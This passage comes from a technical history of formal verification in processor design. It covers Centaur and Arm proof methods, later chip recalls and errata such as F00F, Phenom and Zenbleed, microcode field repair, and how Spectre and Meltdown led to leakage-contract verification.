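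The connection depends on using one specification twice. For each micro-operation, such as an addition, engineers write an ACL2 function that gives the correct result. They prove that the execution unit's RTL matches this function for every input, then use the same function to define the operation in a model of the machine that runs microcode. When they prove that a microcode routine works in this model, they have already proved that the execution unit performs the routine's operations as the model assumes.

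The program that prepared Centaur's microcode for the chip also produced the ACL2 version, so the two still matched when programmers changed a routine. The K5 team had translated its microcode into ACL2 by hand.

Goel, Slobodova and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations*, illustrate the method with an instruction that shifts one register to the right and fills the gap with bits from another. Suppose the first register holds 0123456789ABCDEF in hexadecimal, the second ends in 7788, and the shift is 16 bits, or four hexadecimal digits. The result should be 77880123456789AB. The main steps of Centaur's routine are:

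| Micro-operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the last 16 bits of the second register | 7788 |
| Shift the first register right by 16 bits | 00000123456789AB |
| Shift that result left by 16 bits | 0123456789AB0000 |
| Combine it with the 7788 | 0123456789AB7788 |
| Rotate right by 16 bits | 77880123456789AB |

The proof treats the contents of both registers and the shift distance as variables, so it covers every combination. ACL2 runs the routine symbolically, and a SAT solver searches for any case where the result differs from the x86 specification.

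Longer routines have to be split into blocks, and loops require induction. Davis and colleagues verified a 54-instruction division routine this way, using 11 blocks. They also used about 50 blocks to verify about 800 lines of microcode that decompressed data when the processor started up. Programmers kept changing that code, so Centaur reran the proofs regularly to detect changes that affected them.

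By 2019 Centaur had verified the hardware for about 600 micro-operations on its latest project. About 90 percent of the proofs ran automatically, but operations such as division and floating-point addition still needed human help. The team had also begun to verify complete instructions, from decoding to the final result, but had finished only a small subset of the roughly 3,400 instruction variants.

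This work exposed faults that proofs of the execution units alone could not have found. Some micro-operations accepted an arbitrary value where they needed a zero. One variant of a vector instruction ignored the register that selects which elements to process, and some illegal instructions did not raise the required error.

The largest gaps were in memory access and scheduling. Centaur's model ran one instruction at a time, while the chip overlapped and reordered them. Reading a register was a single step in the model, but on the chip another instruction might not yet have delivered the current value. Intel hired much of Centaur's team in 2021, and it is unclear how much of the proof work continued afterward.

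### Arm checks how instructions interact

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to companies that have the chips manufactured. It developed a method called ISA-Formal that checks for the kind of fault Centaur's proofs could miss, in which each instruction works alone but goes wrong after certain others. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the method's use on eight processors.

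The model checker starts with a processor that has no instructions in progress. It feeds in any sequence of instructions, up to a set length, followed by the instruction under test. Extra code written for each processor extracts the values a programmer would see just before and just after that instruction, and the checker compares the change with the specification. After an addition, for example, the destination register must hold the sum of the two source registers, whatever instructions came before.

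Arm's instruction set for larger processors had 1,280 instruction encodings and a specification of more than 2,500 pages, so writing all these checks by hand would have been slow and error-prone. Arm instead made its official reference manuals machine-readable and wrote a program to translate them into Verilog. A mistake in the manual could still cause a false alarm or hide a fault, so engineers first tested the specification with billions of instructions from their usual processor test suite.

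Arm began with three trials on processors that had already reached "access", the last of its four development stages, when leading customers evaluate a design. One trial found a fault in a processor that could start two instructions at once. Such a processor can save time by forwarding a result directly to a later instruction before storing it. The fault could make a later instruction read its input from the wrong place if an earlier conditional instruction had not taken effect because its condition was false.

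The shortest sequence that triggered the fault had five instructions: one to set the condition, two to produce values and two to use them. The five instructions had to line up with the processor's two pipelines in a particular way. The model checker found such a sequence in two minutes, using about a dozen handwritten properties. Simulation would have needed tests for many combinations of instructions, and different tests for each new processor.

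Arm then applied ISA-Formal to five more processors, three of them in the first stage of development. Before one of the designs could load or store data, Arm found a fault in it that occurred when all the spare internal registers were in use. Testing would normally have found such a fault much later. Across the five processors, a quarter of the faults affected floating-point and vector instructions, and 21 percent affected memory instructions. ISA-Formal didn't check the floating-point unit or the memory system, so these faults were in the surrounding control logic.

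Most processors needed about 2,500 lines of extra code, and in the trials junior engineers did most of the work under expert supervision. Arm preferred automatic model checking to theorem proving partly because it was hard to hire enough experts. However, its results cover only sequences up to the chosen length. A complete check of the processor would also have to cover instruction fetching, memory management and exception handling.

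Another Arm team, in Austin, used commercial tools on its high-end Cortex-A processors. *Arm Cortex-A processor team focuses on formal* (Edwards, 2018) reports that the team began in late 2013 and expanded the work a year later. The team found most faults before or during alpha, the second development stage, and nearly two-thirds of those it tracked were in the memory system. Proof also became the main method for checking floating-point logic.

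The Austin team had hoped to share properties and constraints between proof and simulation, as IBM did, but found that relatively few were valuable for both. IBM's approach may therefore depend on designing the two kinds of checking together from the start.

### Which explanation fits best

| Company | Early formal work | Reasons on record |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Research from 1990, own group from 1995 | The recall, then good results on later chips |
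| AMD | Division on the K5, 1995 | The Pentium flaw and an unusual division algorithm |
| IBM | RuleBase, from 1993 | Faults on earlier processors |
| Centaur | Execution units, by 2009 | Operands too wide for testing to cover |
| Arm | Cortex-A processors, by 2013 | Complex designs, safety-critical uses and earlier detection of faults |

A competitor's loss cannot explain why IBM started. It also cannot explain the work at Rockwell Collins, an avionics company that, according to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, verified the microcode of its AAMP5 processor in 1993 and 1994. Centaur and Arm adopted proof so long after 1994 that the recall was probably at most a distant influence. Neither Reid and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues mention the recall, although technical papers often leave out the business reasons for a project.

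The cost of respins fits IBM's experience better. A small team that saves one manufacturing run per chip can justify its budget without a rare disaster. Arm's incentive was to find faults before customers built chips around a design. Managers could also act on a risk before anything had gone wrong. Agrawal's *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU* explains that Arm used formal verification on one new feature because it was both critical and a major change to the design.

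Better tools are the most convincing explanation for when and how widely companies used proof. In 1996 RuleBase could start with at most a few thousand bits of state. By 2011 IBM's tools could take a memory-management unit with 124,297 bits of state, reduce it automatically to 125 bits, and complete a proof in about 17 minutes. A recall could have persuaded managers to spend more in 1995, but it could not have made the tools of the time this capable. Baumgartner thinks expanding formal verification much earlier would probably have been unwise, because the tools could not have handled the work.

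The recall may still have helped these companies indirectly by attracting venture capital to toolmakers. But Singhal's own company, Jasper, which developed the main tool that Arm's Austin team later used, at first failed to raise any in a market with more than ten competitors. The chipmaker NVIDIA saved it in 2002 by investing in return for future licences.

Specialists also spread the methods from company to company. Anna Slobodova worked on Intel's Core i7 proofs before joining Centaur, and Rob Sumners moved there from AMD. Steven German, who had proved SRT division correct with Clarke and Zhao, contributed to IBM's work on the POWER7. At Arm, the Austin team got started with help from Oski Technology, a consultancy that Singhal had also founded. The work still needed funding, and Vikram Khosa, an engineer on the Austin team, called management support "absolutely critical".

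## Later recalls and errata, 1997–2026

In 2011 Intel expected to spend $700 million repairing and replacing a faulty support chip. Allowing for inflation, that is almost exactly what the Pentium recall cost. But the cause was a transistor that wore out, which a proof about the chip's logic could not have revealed. The other later failures with large published costs were electrical too. Chipmakers could usually deal with logic faults by updating software, so those faults cost them much less and gave managers less reason to pay for proof.

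### The F00F hang, 1997

In November 1997 an anonymous message on an internet newsgroup warned that a program could freeze any Pentium, whatever its operating system. The cause was a single illegal instruction beginning with the hexadecimal bytes F0 0F. Robert Collins, in *The Pentium F00F Bug*, recorded the failure with a logic analyser, which shows the signals entering and leaving a chip.

The instruction normally compares a value in memory with one in the processor's registers. The illegal version names a register where the memory address should be, and has a "lock" prefix, which is only allowed on instructions that read from memory and then write to it. The processor should reject the instruction and jump to an error handler in the operating system. The Pentium recognised the instruction as illegal, but wrongly marked its next two memory reads, which fetch the handler's address, as locked.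 A locked read reserves the connection to memory until a locked write follows. The processor never made that write, so it stopped until someone restarted the computer.

Any user of a shared server could bring down the whole machine by running the instruction. For the owners of such servers, this was arguably a worse fault than the division flaw in the same processor family, but Intel did not recall the chips. Within a week it announced workarounds for almost any operating system. One marks the memory that holds the handler's address as read-only. Because of the mistaken lock, the processor behaves as if it is about to write there, which triggers a different error and returns control to the operating system. Collins found simpler workarounds that changed how the processor cached that memory, but nobody had tested them thoroughly.

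Proofs of the instruction decoder alone, like those Intel later did for the Pentium 4, would not have caught this fault, since the Pentium correctly identified the instruction as illegal. A model checker would have needed a property about memory access, such as "a locked write always follows a locked read", and a description of the inputs that included illegal instructions.

### Two recalls in 2000

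In May 2000 Intel recalled about a million circuit boards because of a faulty memory translator hub, a chip that let boards designed for an expensive new type of memory use the ordinary type. Electrical noise could make computers with these boards restart or hang. Richtmyer (2000), in *Intel conducts chip recall*, puts the cost at $200 million. Intel appears to have responded by abandoning the product. OS/2 Museum's *The Cape Cod Disaster* describes the recall as the end of both the boards and the hub.

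In August Intel also recalled its fastest processor, the 1.13 GHz Pentium III. Enthusiast websites had found that it failed to complete a standard benchmark and could not compile Linux. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz*, Intel had remained confident in the chip until further tests showed that it failed within its specified operating conditions. An Intel spokesman told Richtmyer that a circuit failed when certain software ran at certain voltages and temperatures.

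A chip's slowest signals limit its clock speed. At 1.13 GHz, a signal has 0.885 nanoseconds to get through a chain of gates before the next clock tick, compared with 1 nanosecond at 1 GHz. In *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III*, Krewell (2000) expected Intel to change the circuits that were too slow, and wrote that the design could not go any faster in that manufacturing process. Intel was competing with AMD over clock speed, and AMD announced a 1.1 GHz processor in the same week.

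In RTL, every signal is assumed to arrive in time, so a proof about the RTL would have passed. Engineers check delays with separate timing tools and by testing finished chips. Intel planned further tests and an improved production screen, the test that decides which chips are good enough to sell. This seems to be the only documented change in checking after any of the failures described here, and it concerned manufactured chips rather than the design. The recall cost very little because Intel had shipped few of the processors and could sell them as 1 GHz models.

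### AMD's Phenom, 2007

AMD's first quad-core processors, the Phenom for desktops and the "Barcelona" Opteron for servers, had a logic fault that could corrupt data. AMD called it erratum 298.

Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and the operating system keeps a page table that records where the data are stored. Each entry has an "accessed" bit and a "dirty" bit, which show whether a program has read or changed the data. The processor keeps copies of recently used entries in its caches. In these chips, each core had its own second-level (L2) cache, and all four shared a third-level (L3) cache. The same piece of data should never have been in a core's L2 and in the L3 at the same time.

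AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained* describes how the chip could break this rule:

| Event | Core 1's L2 | Shared L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Core 1 starts to update the bits of an entry | Old entry | Nothing |
| Another cache operation pushes the old entry out | Nothing | Old entry |
| Core 1 finishes and stores its version | Updated entry | Old entry |

If core 1 later moves its version to the L3 as well, the two copies conflict and the processor reports an error. If another core loads the old entry first and changes it, two cores have different versions of the same data. The system may then hang or silently corrupt data. AMD knew of two ordinary software combinations that triggered the fault, one of them a standard benchmark running on 64-bit Windows Vista.

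AMD knew about the erratum before it launched the Phenom. It stopped shipping the Opterons to major server makers but continued to sell Phenoms, relying on an update to the BIOS, the program that starts a computer. An AMD marketing manager told The Tech Report, a hardware news site, that the update disabled the faulty logic, and AMD said this could reduce performance by up to 10 percent. When the site tested the update, programs slowed by 13.9 percent on average and by as much as half, according to TechPowerUp's *Phenom BIOS Fix Causes 14% Performance Hit* (2007).

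AMD also wrote a faster workaround for Linux. According to AMD's Elsie Wahlig, the fault can occur only when the processor has to set an accessed or dirty bit. The modified operating system sets both bits in advance and tracks their real values itself, so the processor never performs the faulty operation. AMD offered this only as a demonstration. It fixed the fault permanently in a new version of the chip, which moves an entry to the L3 as soon as a core has changed it. The new chip was ready by March 2008, about four months after the Phenom's launch. AMD (2008) had added the fault to its public errata list in February.

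Cache rules like these had been a common subject for model checking since before the Pentium recall. A checker could have found the fault by testing the rule that no entry is ever in both caches, but only if its model included the special way the chip updated page-table entries, rather than treating them like ordinary data. By 2015 AMD's engineers had tried commercial model checkers on cache controllers, but it is unclear whether they did so in response to erratum 298.

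### The 6-series chipset, 2011

Intel's 6-series chipset connected its new processors to disks and other devices. Four of its six disk drive ports depended on a clock circuit in which one transistor received too high a voltage. AnandTech's *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug* explains that the voltage made the transistor leak current, and that the leak could grow over time. Eventually the four ports could slow down or stop working.

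Intel found the problem through its own continuing quality checks, just after the chipset went on sale. The journalist Peter Clarke (2011) reports in *Intel has late metal fix for design error* that the chip had passed rigorous functional tests at both Intel and the computer makers. Those tests were unlikely to catch the problem, because new chips worked correctly and only a small percentage would ever fail. Intel corrected the design by changing the chip's metal wiring.

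The $700 million estimate for repairs and replacements comes from SecurityWeek's *Intel Identifies Chipset Design Flaw*. That was about 1.6 percent of Intel's sales in the previous year, whereas the Pentium charge had been about 4 percent. The loss was therefore easier to absorb, though the two sums were nearly equal after inflation. To prevent a repeat, Intel would have needed better checks on voltages and ageing rather than on logic.

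### From Haswell to Zen 5, 2014–2025

Intel's Haswell processors introduced transactional memory, which lets a program make several changes to memory as if they happened at once. The processor makes the changes provisionally and discards them if another core interferes. In August 2014 Intel disclosed a bug, found by a software developer outside the company, that could make the feature cause unpredictable behaviour under a complex set of timing conditions. Intel has not published the detailed cause. A microcode update switched the feature off on Haswell and on the first chips of the next generation. Buyers lost a feature they had paid for, but their software continued to work because few programs used transactional memory yet and those that did normally had a fallback.

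In early 2017 Intel disclosed that a clock output on the Atom C2000, a low-power processor for servers and network equipment, could stop working after prolonged use. The computer needed this signal to read its start-up program, so an affected machine might never start again. Cisco warned customers that a clock component in some of its products could fail after about 18 months, and took a charge of $125 million for repairs. Intel also set money aside but did not say how much. The remedies were a change to the circuit board and a new version of the chip.

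Zenbleed, which Tavis Ormandy of Google made public in July 2023, was a logic fault in AMD's Zen 2 processors. These processors keep register contents in a shared pool of storage. When an instruction clears the upper half of a register, the processor sets a flag marking that half as zero, instead of writing zeros, and returns the storage to the pool. Like other fast processors, it also predicts which way a program will branch and runs instructions in advance. If it has cleared a register after a wrong prediction, it undoes the operation by removing the flag. By then, however, the storage may contain another program's data, such as part of a password, and the program that cleared the register can read it.

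Ormandy found Zenbleed by running each of a set of random programs twice, the second time with barriers that stopped instructions from overlapping, and comparing the final results, much as DEC had compared a simulated chip with an existing computer. AMD fixed the fault with a microcode update, and until it was available, users could set a control bit to switch off the faulty optimisation. Zenbleed left a wrong value in a register, unlike Spectre and related leaks, which occur even when every register ends up with the right value. An ordinary specification of the instruction set was therefore enough to show that something had failed.

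In 2024 Intel investigated crashes in its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors. TechPowerUp quotes the company's finding that a microcode algorithm was requesting too high a voltage. Intel later traced the damage to a clock circuit in the processor cores, and found that the circuit aged too quickly at high voltage and temperature. New microcode corrected the requests but could not repair chips that were already damaged, so Intel extended the warranty by two years and replaced failed processors. Intel has not published the total cost.

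A fault disclosed in 2025 affected an instruction in AMD's Zen 5 processors that supplies random numbers for uses such as encryption keys. The 16-bit and 32-bit forms returned zero too often while reporting success. Programs could use the 64-bit form instead until AMD supplied updated microcode.

### What proof could have caught

In the table, "yes" means that the faulty design broke a rule that engineers could have stated about the RTL, whether or not the tools of the time could have completed the proof.

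| Failure | Cause | Published cost | Remedy | Could proof of the RTL have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F00F hang, 1997 | Locked read with no write after it | None | Operating-system workaround | Yes |
| Memory translator hub, 2000 | Electrical noise | $200 million | Recall | No |
| 1.13 GHz Pentium III, 2000 | Circuit failed at some voltages and temperatures | Negligible | Recall | No |
| Phenom erratum 298, 2007 | Two versions of one page-table entry | None | BIOS update, then a new version of the chip | Yes |
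| 6-series chipset, 2011 | Ageing transistor | $700 million | Replacement | No |
| Haswell transactional memory, 2014 | Rare timing conditions, details unpublished | None | Microcode update that disabled the feature | Probably |
| Atom C2000, 2017 | Clock output that failed with use | $125 million at Cisco | Board repair, new version of the chip | No |
| Zenbleed, 2023 | Error in undoing a wrong guess | None | Microcode update or control bit | Yes |
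| Intel 13th and 14th generation, 2024 | Excess voltage and ageing | None | Microcode update, replacement | No, for the ageing |
| Zen 5 random numbers, 2025 | False report of success, details unpublished | None | Microcode update | Possibly |

All the large published costs came from faults that proof of the RTL could not have caught. The logic faults still forced AMD to hold back its new server processors for months and deprived Phenom owners of some of the speed they had paid for. Unlike the Pentium charge, neither loss appears as a single figure in a company's accounts, so engineers would have found either harder to use as an argument for more proof.

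The failure of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core processors is the least clear case. Engineers could have proved that the microcode never requested more than a certain voltage, but someone would first have needed to know what limit was safe over years of use.

### How field repair works

Gwennap (1997) describes how microcode updates worked on the P6, the design behind the Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The original microcode was in read-only memory. The chip also had a writable memory with room for 60 microinstructions, and several "match registers", each of which could hold the address of a faulty step.

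Suppose an instruction runs the microcode steps at addresses 100 to 105, and the step at 103 is wrong. The update puts 103 in a match register and a corrected step in the writable memory. When the processor reaches 103, it jumps to the corrected step and then returns to 104. The extra jump takes a little time, but programs need no changes.

An update could also disable parts of the processor, such as branch prediction or certain buffers, using a short routine that ran as soon as the chip loaded the update. The chip would then work correctly but often more slowly. Intel's update for Haswell disabled transactional memory instead of repairing it.

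The writable memory loses its contents when the processor resets, so the BIOS has to load the update each time the computer starts. Each version of the chip needed its own 2,048-byte update. To save space, most BIOS makers included updates for only the two or three latest versions, so some older chips could be left without one. Later operating systems could also load updates, which made it easier to deliver them to computers whose owners never updated the BIOS.

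Intel encrypted its microcode updates to stop attackers from writing their own. Field repair still created a new risk. In 2025, Google researchers found a weakness in how AMD's processors checked that an update was genuine, which let someone with full control of a computer load unauthorised microcode.

Many faults cannot be fixed with microcode updates. The P6 carried out most instructions directly in hardware, and Intel admitted to Gwennap that updatable microcode would not have fixed the Pentium's hard-wired division table. For the 1997 flag erratum, Intel chose a software workaround over a microcode update. By then it had used updates to fix only a handful of the P6's errata.

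Operating systems and compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions, can avoid some of the remaining faults. One version of the MIPS R4400 processor jumped to the wrong place on about one in 22,000 randomly located jump instructions. New compilers avoided the problem, but existing programs remained at risk. Arm's customers apply many such workarounds in firmware, the low-level software that runs before the operating system. Arm's *errata framework* (2022) describes a plan to bring the workarounds for all the company's 64-bit processors into one system.

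When a bug escapes verification, the cost of a full recall is proportional to the number of chips sold, but a software update costs about as much to write and test for ten thousand chips as for ten million. Being able to repair chips in the field can also make a company more willing to sell a chip with a known fault, as AMD did with the Phenom.

Intel concentrated its proofs on fixed arithmetic circuits, which benefit least from field repair, though its stated reason was that bugs had escaped verification in the past. Control logic is harder to prove correct, but companies more often had a cheaper way to deal with its bugs.

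### The Pentium flaw and updatable microcode

The dates of the Pentium Pro make it unlikely that the division flaw led to the invention of field repair, although people often say it did. For example, Welcome to the Jungle's *The Pentium Chip Error* (2020) is subtitled "A Miscalculation That Led to Reloadable Microcode".

Intel (1995) traces the central idea of the P6 to 1990, and *P6 Underscores Intel's Lead* (Gwennap, 1995) dates the start of the project to late 1991. Intel had delivered working samples to computer makers by 16 February 1995, just over three months after the division flaw became public. It had considered the flaw trivial until the public outcry. Three months would have been very little time to add a writable memory and match registers to a nearly finished processor, manufacture it and send out samples.

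According to Intel's account, as Gwennap reported it in 1997, engineers originally intended updatable microcode only for debugging. This makes sense, because it is most useful when engineers are testing the first manufactured chips. After the expensive recall, Intel decided to make the feature available in the field and worked with BIOS makers to distribute updates. The flaw therefore probably changed how Intel used updatable microcode rather than causing Intel to develop it. Intel could have added some of the protection against tampering later, since the Pentium Pro did not go on sale until November 1995.

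The idea of updating microcode was not new. Gwennap notes that some high-end computers also allowed it. Ludloff's *microcode update feature* (1997) cites a 1992 DEC document about a VAX computer with 1,024 words of user-writable microcode memory. Ludloff also suspected, based on an undocumented instruction, that a processor launched in 1994 by NexGen, a small rival of Intel, had a similar feature.

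### Whether errata became rarer

Published errata lists do not show that faults became rarer. They are also a poor measure of design quality, because their length depends on how hard a company looks for faults and how many it discloses.

Gwennap's *Pentium Pro Debuts with Few Bugs* reports that in 1995 Intel published 30 errata for the Pentium Pro within days of its launch, ten of which it had already fixed in the current version. DEC listed no outstanding functional errata for its Alpha 21064. Gwennap thought this impressive but suspected the Alpha had more undiscovered faults, because it had fewer users and DEC had tested it less. Intel was still running random tests on the Pentium more than two years after its launch, and its own tests had found most of the recently listed faults. Cyrix, IBM and Motorola published no errata lists for their PC processors.

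Later errata lists were longer. Intel's list for the Core 2 Duo had 129 entries, and Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote that makers found tens or even hundreds of design errors in almost every modern processor after shipping it.

The largest collection is *RemembERR*, a database released in 2022. It contains every public erratum for the first 12 generations of Intel's Core processors and for AMD's processors since 2008. Two researchers classified each erratum independently, then resolved their disagreements.

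| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the lists | 2,057 | 506 |
| Different faults | 743 | 385 |
| Average entries per fault | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Share with no suggested workaround | 35.9% | 28.1% |

Intel's total averages about 170 entries per generation, but many are repeats. Some faults persisted through 11 generations, so a long list does not necessarily mean that designers kept making new mistakes. Intel had apparently decided that some old faults were not worth fixing. *ISAAC* (2025) gives the example of an entry for Intel's 12th-generation processors, which may save a floating-point data pointer incorrectly. The Pentium Pro's list in 1995 already included an error in calculating what appears to be the same pointer, marked "no fix planned", although the two faults may have different causes.

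Chips also became much more complicated. Intel found and corrected about 1,200 design errors in the Pentium Pro before production, and about 8,500 in the Pentium 4. If checking had not improved, the number of faults in finished chips would probably have grown about as quickly. The Core 2 Duo's errata list was about four times as long as the Pentium Pro's, but the chip had 53 times as many transistors (291 million, up from 5.5 million). Transistor counts overstate the growth in complexity, because much of the increase was cache memory, which repeats the same simple circuit. On the other hand, the Pentium Pro's list dates from its launch, while the Core 2 Duo's had had more time to grow.

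About half of the faults in *RemembERR* appear only when at least two kinds of trigger occur together. The most common triggers are changes to configuration registers, changes of power state, and throttling, in which a chip slows down to limit its power use. *SPECS* (2015) examined 301 errata from seven years of commercial processors and judged 28 of them, about 9 percent, critical for security.

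Wrong arithmetic results are not prominent in these findings, but proof may not be the reason. They were not prominent in the Pentium Pro's first errata list either, which came before Intel had verified a complete floating-point unit. Most of the 30 errata on that list concerned memory, debugging, or multiprocessor systems.

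## Spectre, Meltdown and the limits of the specification, 2018 onward

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses that let a program learn secrets such as another program's passwords. The affected processors still returned the right result for every instruction and met their specifications, so even a complete proof that their results were correct would not have revealed the weaknesses.

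### How correct results can leak secrets

A processor can read recently used data from its cache in a few clock cycles, while reading main memory can take hundreds. A program's running time therefore depends partly on what the processor has read recently, and anyone who measures that time can learn something about those reads. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives a simpler example. Some processors finish a multiplication early if one of the numbers is zero, so the time taken to multiply by a secret number can show whether the secret is zero, even though the product is always right.

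Speculative execution, which runs instructions in advance on a predicted branch, makes the problem much worse. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. The registers and memory then hold the correct values, but the cache still shows traces of what the discarded instructions read, which may include data the program would never have touched if it had run in the proper order. Spectre exploits these wrong predictions, while Meltdown exploits the short delay between an attempt to read forbidden memory and the error that stops it.

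### A rule missing from the specification

The Pentium's division unit broke a clear rule by returning wrong quotients, but Spectre involved no such violation. Under the usual definition, which Reineke formalizes, a processor is correct if its registers and memory hold what the instruction set prescribes each time an instruction finishes. The definition sets no limits on how many clock cycles an instruction takes or what the cache contains. This is deliberate, since it lets designers build faster processors that still run old programs.

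Meltdown exploits a similar gap in the specification. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, explain that a load instruction must return the value in memory unless the load causes an error. If it causes an error, the specification is likely to leave the returned value open, because the processor will discard it anyway. A chip that briefly passes on the secret value therefore meets this specification as well as one that passes on a zero.

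Intel had invested in proof for more than twenty years by then. McLellan, reporting a 2019 talk by Eli Singerman of Intel, writes that these processors would have passed even the most powerful formal tool. Their specifications covered what a processor should do but not what it shouldn't, and a tool can only prove a property that someone has stated.

This reply is right, but programmers had already assumed something close to the missing property, even though no specification required chip designers to provide it. Cryptographers had known about timing attacks for years and had developed rules for "constant-time" programs. Such a program must not branch on a secret, use a secret to choose a memory address, or give a secret to an instruction whose timing depends on its operands. These rules work only if the processor leaks nothing else, and Spectre showed that modern processors leaked in other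 ways.

### What the episode cost

According to a court order in *Ali v. Intel Corporation et al*, a suit by investors, a Google analyst told Intel, AMD and Arm about the problem on 1 June 2017, seven months before the public disclosure. Intel relied on updates to microcode and other software rather than a recall, as chipmakers had for most logic faults since the Pentium. In March 2018 it announced that it had redesigned parts of its next processors to block Meltdown and one variant of Spectre.

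Singerman said Intel had been fixing processors that had been in use for seven years, and that the fixes reduced performance and cost a lot of money. Intel doesn't seem to have published the total cost, so it is hard to compare with the $475 million charge for the Pentium.

Customers sued Intel over chips going back to 2006. Bloomberg Law's *Intel Shakes Off Suits Over Microprocessor Security Flaws* (2021) reports that they alleged two defects, which they called "Unauthorized Access" and "Incomplete Undo", and complained that Intel's patches had slowed their computers. In March 2021 a federal judge in Oregon dismissed some claims permanently and others provisionally. The final dismissal came the following year, according to Inside Class Actions' *court dismisses class claims related to cyber vulnerability embargo* (2022). An appeals court upheld it in November 2023, according to Williams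 & Connolly (2023), a law firm that represented Intel.

The plaintiffs had also accused Intel of knowing about the defects without disclosing them. In 1994 Intel's silence about the division flaw had helped turn customers against it, but by 2017 security researchers and companies commonly agreed to keep a weakness secret while the companies prepared fixes. Inside Class Actions argues that if the claims had gone ahead, companies might have faced more legal risk for trying to fix problems before attackers learned of them.

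### Searching for leaks with Intel's existing proofs

Intel's verification changed after 2018. Singerman said in 2019 that the company had "just started" to use formal methods for processor security. In 2021, Bar Kama and Kaivola, both Intel engineers, described searching for leaks in the execution cluster of a new Core processor. Intel already used symbolic simulation to prove that this cluster, which now handled more than 5,000 microinstructions, produced correct results.

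The cluster has no record of which data are secret, and the same wires carry secret and harmless data at different times. Bar Kama and Kaivola therefore treated everything except a microinstruction's own inputs as secret and required each result to depend only on those inputs.

If a specification defines the whole result and engineers have proved that the circuit meets it, the requirement is automatically satisfied. But some specifications leave part of the result undefined. For example, the specification for an 8-bit operation may leave the upper half of a 16-bit result undefined so that designers can use the smallest or fastest circuit.

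Old data can end up in the undefined part of an output because chips save power by stopping the clock in idle circuits. Suppose a 16-bit operation produces 215A in hexadecimal, and an 8-bit operation then produces B3. The clock for the upper half doesn't tick during the 8-bit operation, so that half still holds 21 and the output is 21B3. An ordinary proof doesn't check the upper half, since the specification allows any value there. But the 21 is left over from the earlier operation, which may have been part of a different program.

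Symbolic simulation made such leftovers easy to detect because every input variable has a name. For each output bit, the engineers' software listed the variables in the formula and flagged any that weren't inputs of the current microinstruction, so they didn't need to decide what the undefined part should contain. The software also flagged every X, the value for "unknown", since an X could have come from anywhere. The engineers applied the check to the roughly 2,000 microinstructions that write to the main result buses.

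| Outcome | Share of microinstructions |
|---|---|
| The specification fixed the whole result | 89.4% |
| Part of the result was undefined, but it depended only on the proper inputs | 8.4% |
| Part of the result was undefined, and the check failed | 2.2% |

The 2.2 percent comes to about 44 microinstructions. A failed check did not always mean a leak, because the simulation also covered states that the real chip could never reach, so engineers had to trace each suspicious value back through the circuit. They found the first real leak in less than a month. After six to eight weeks of work, Bar Kama and Kaivola had found several kinds of leak, all previously unknown.

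The leaks also appeared in ordinary simulation once the engineers knew what to look for. Earlier tests had missed them because none checked the undefined bits. Intel dealt with the leaks before it finished the design, so they did not become security faults in the product. The simplest remedy was to write zeros to the undefined bits. Another was to run the clock for one extra cycle to clear the old data. Either could make the chip slightly larger or increase its power use.

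This check would not have found Spectre, because it examines the values an operation returns and not how long the operation takes. It is closer to Meltdown, which also depends on a result that the specification leaves open, but the circuits mainly responsible for Meltdown are outside the execution cluster. The work took so little time because Intel already had a specification and a simulation set-up for every microinstruction in the cluster, which it had built up through the programme of arithmetic proofs it began after the Pentium flaw.

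### Contracts that say what may leak

A hardware–software leakage contract supplies the rule that was missing in 2018. It specifies what each instruction may reveal, and a processor satisfies it by revealing nothing more. More exactly, if two runs start with the same contents in the caches and other hidden parts of the processor, and the contract lists the same information for both, an attacker who measures timing must not be able to tell them apart.

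Reineke illustrates this with a processor that takes 32 clock cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The table compares three possible contracts.

| Division | Clock cycles | Contract A: reveals the dividend | Contract B: reveals the divisor | Contract C: reveals whether the divisor is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ÷ 7 | 32 | 6 | 7 | No |
| 6 ÷ 8 | 32 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 6 ÷ 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | Yes |

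The processor violates contract A because 6 ÷ 7 and 6 ÷ 1 take different times, although A treats them as the same. It satisfies contract B, but B restricts programmers more than necessary because it treats 6 ÷ 7 and 6 ÷ 8 as different when they take equally long. Contract C describes the leak exactly.

With contract B, a programmer who doesn't know how the processor works inside can protect a secret by never using it as a divisor. Programmers still have to avoid writing code that reveals the secret through its own timing. If a program waits one second for one value of a secret and 100 seconds for another, no processor can hide the difference.

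### How large a design researchers can check

To prove that a design satisfies a contract, researchers often run a model checker on two copies of its RTL. Both copies receive the same public data but different secrets, and the tool has to show that their timing never differs. The second copy doubles the number of stored bits, which makes state explosion worse.

Wang, Mohr and colleagues (2025) also automated the writing of the contract in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors*. Their tool drafts a contract from test runs, searches for a leak that the contract misses, and revises the contract until a proof succeeds. This worked on six small processors that execute instructions in order. The contract for one of them, a version of the Ibex processor with a tiny cache, was much too broad because it listed the full address of every load, although the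 cache revealed only whether a program had used the same address twice in a row.

Faster processors execute instructions out of order, as soon as their inputs are ready, and are much harder to check. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) covers three such designs, including a simplified one its researchers built, and notes that larger ones remain a challenge. The usual test case is BOOM, an open-source processor from Berkeley. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) reports that BOOM has more than 500,000 bits of state. The researchers replaced complex parts such as the caches with simpler stand-ins, which left about 47,000 bits for the proof.

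In 2025 *H-Houdini* presented the first mostly automatic proofs for every size of BOOM, but they cover only a limited property. They identify a set of instructions, such as addition, that cannot leak secrets through timing as long as a program uses no others. As Reineke points out, the set excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data.

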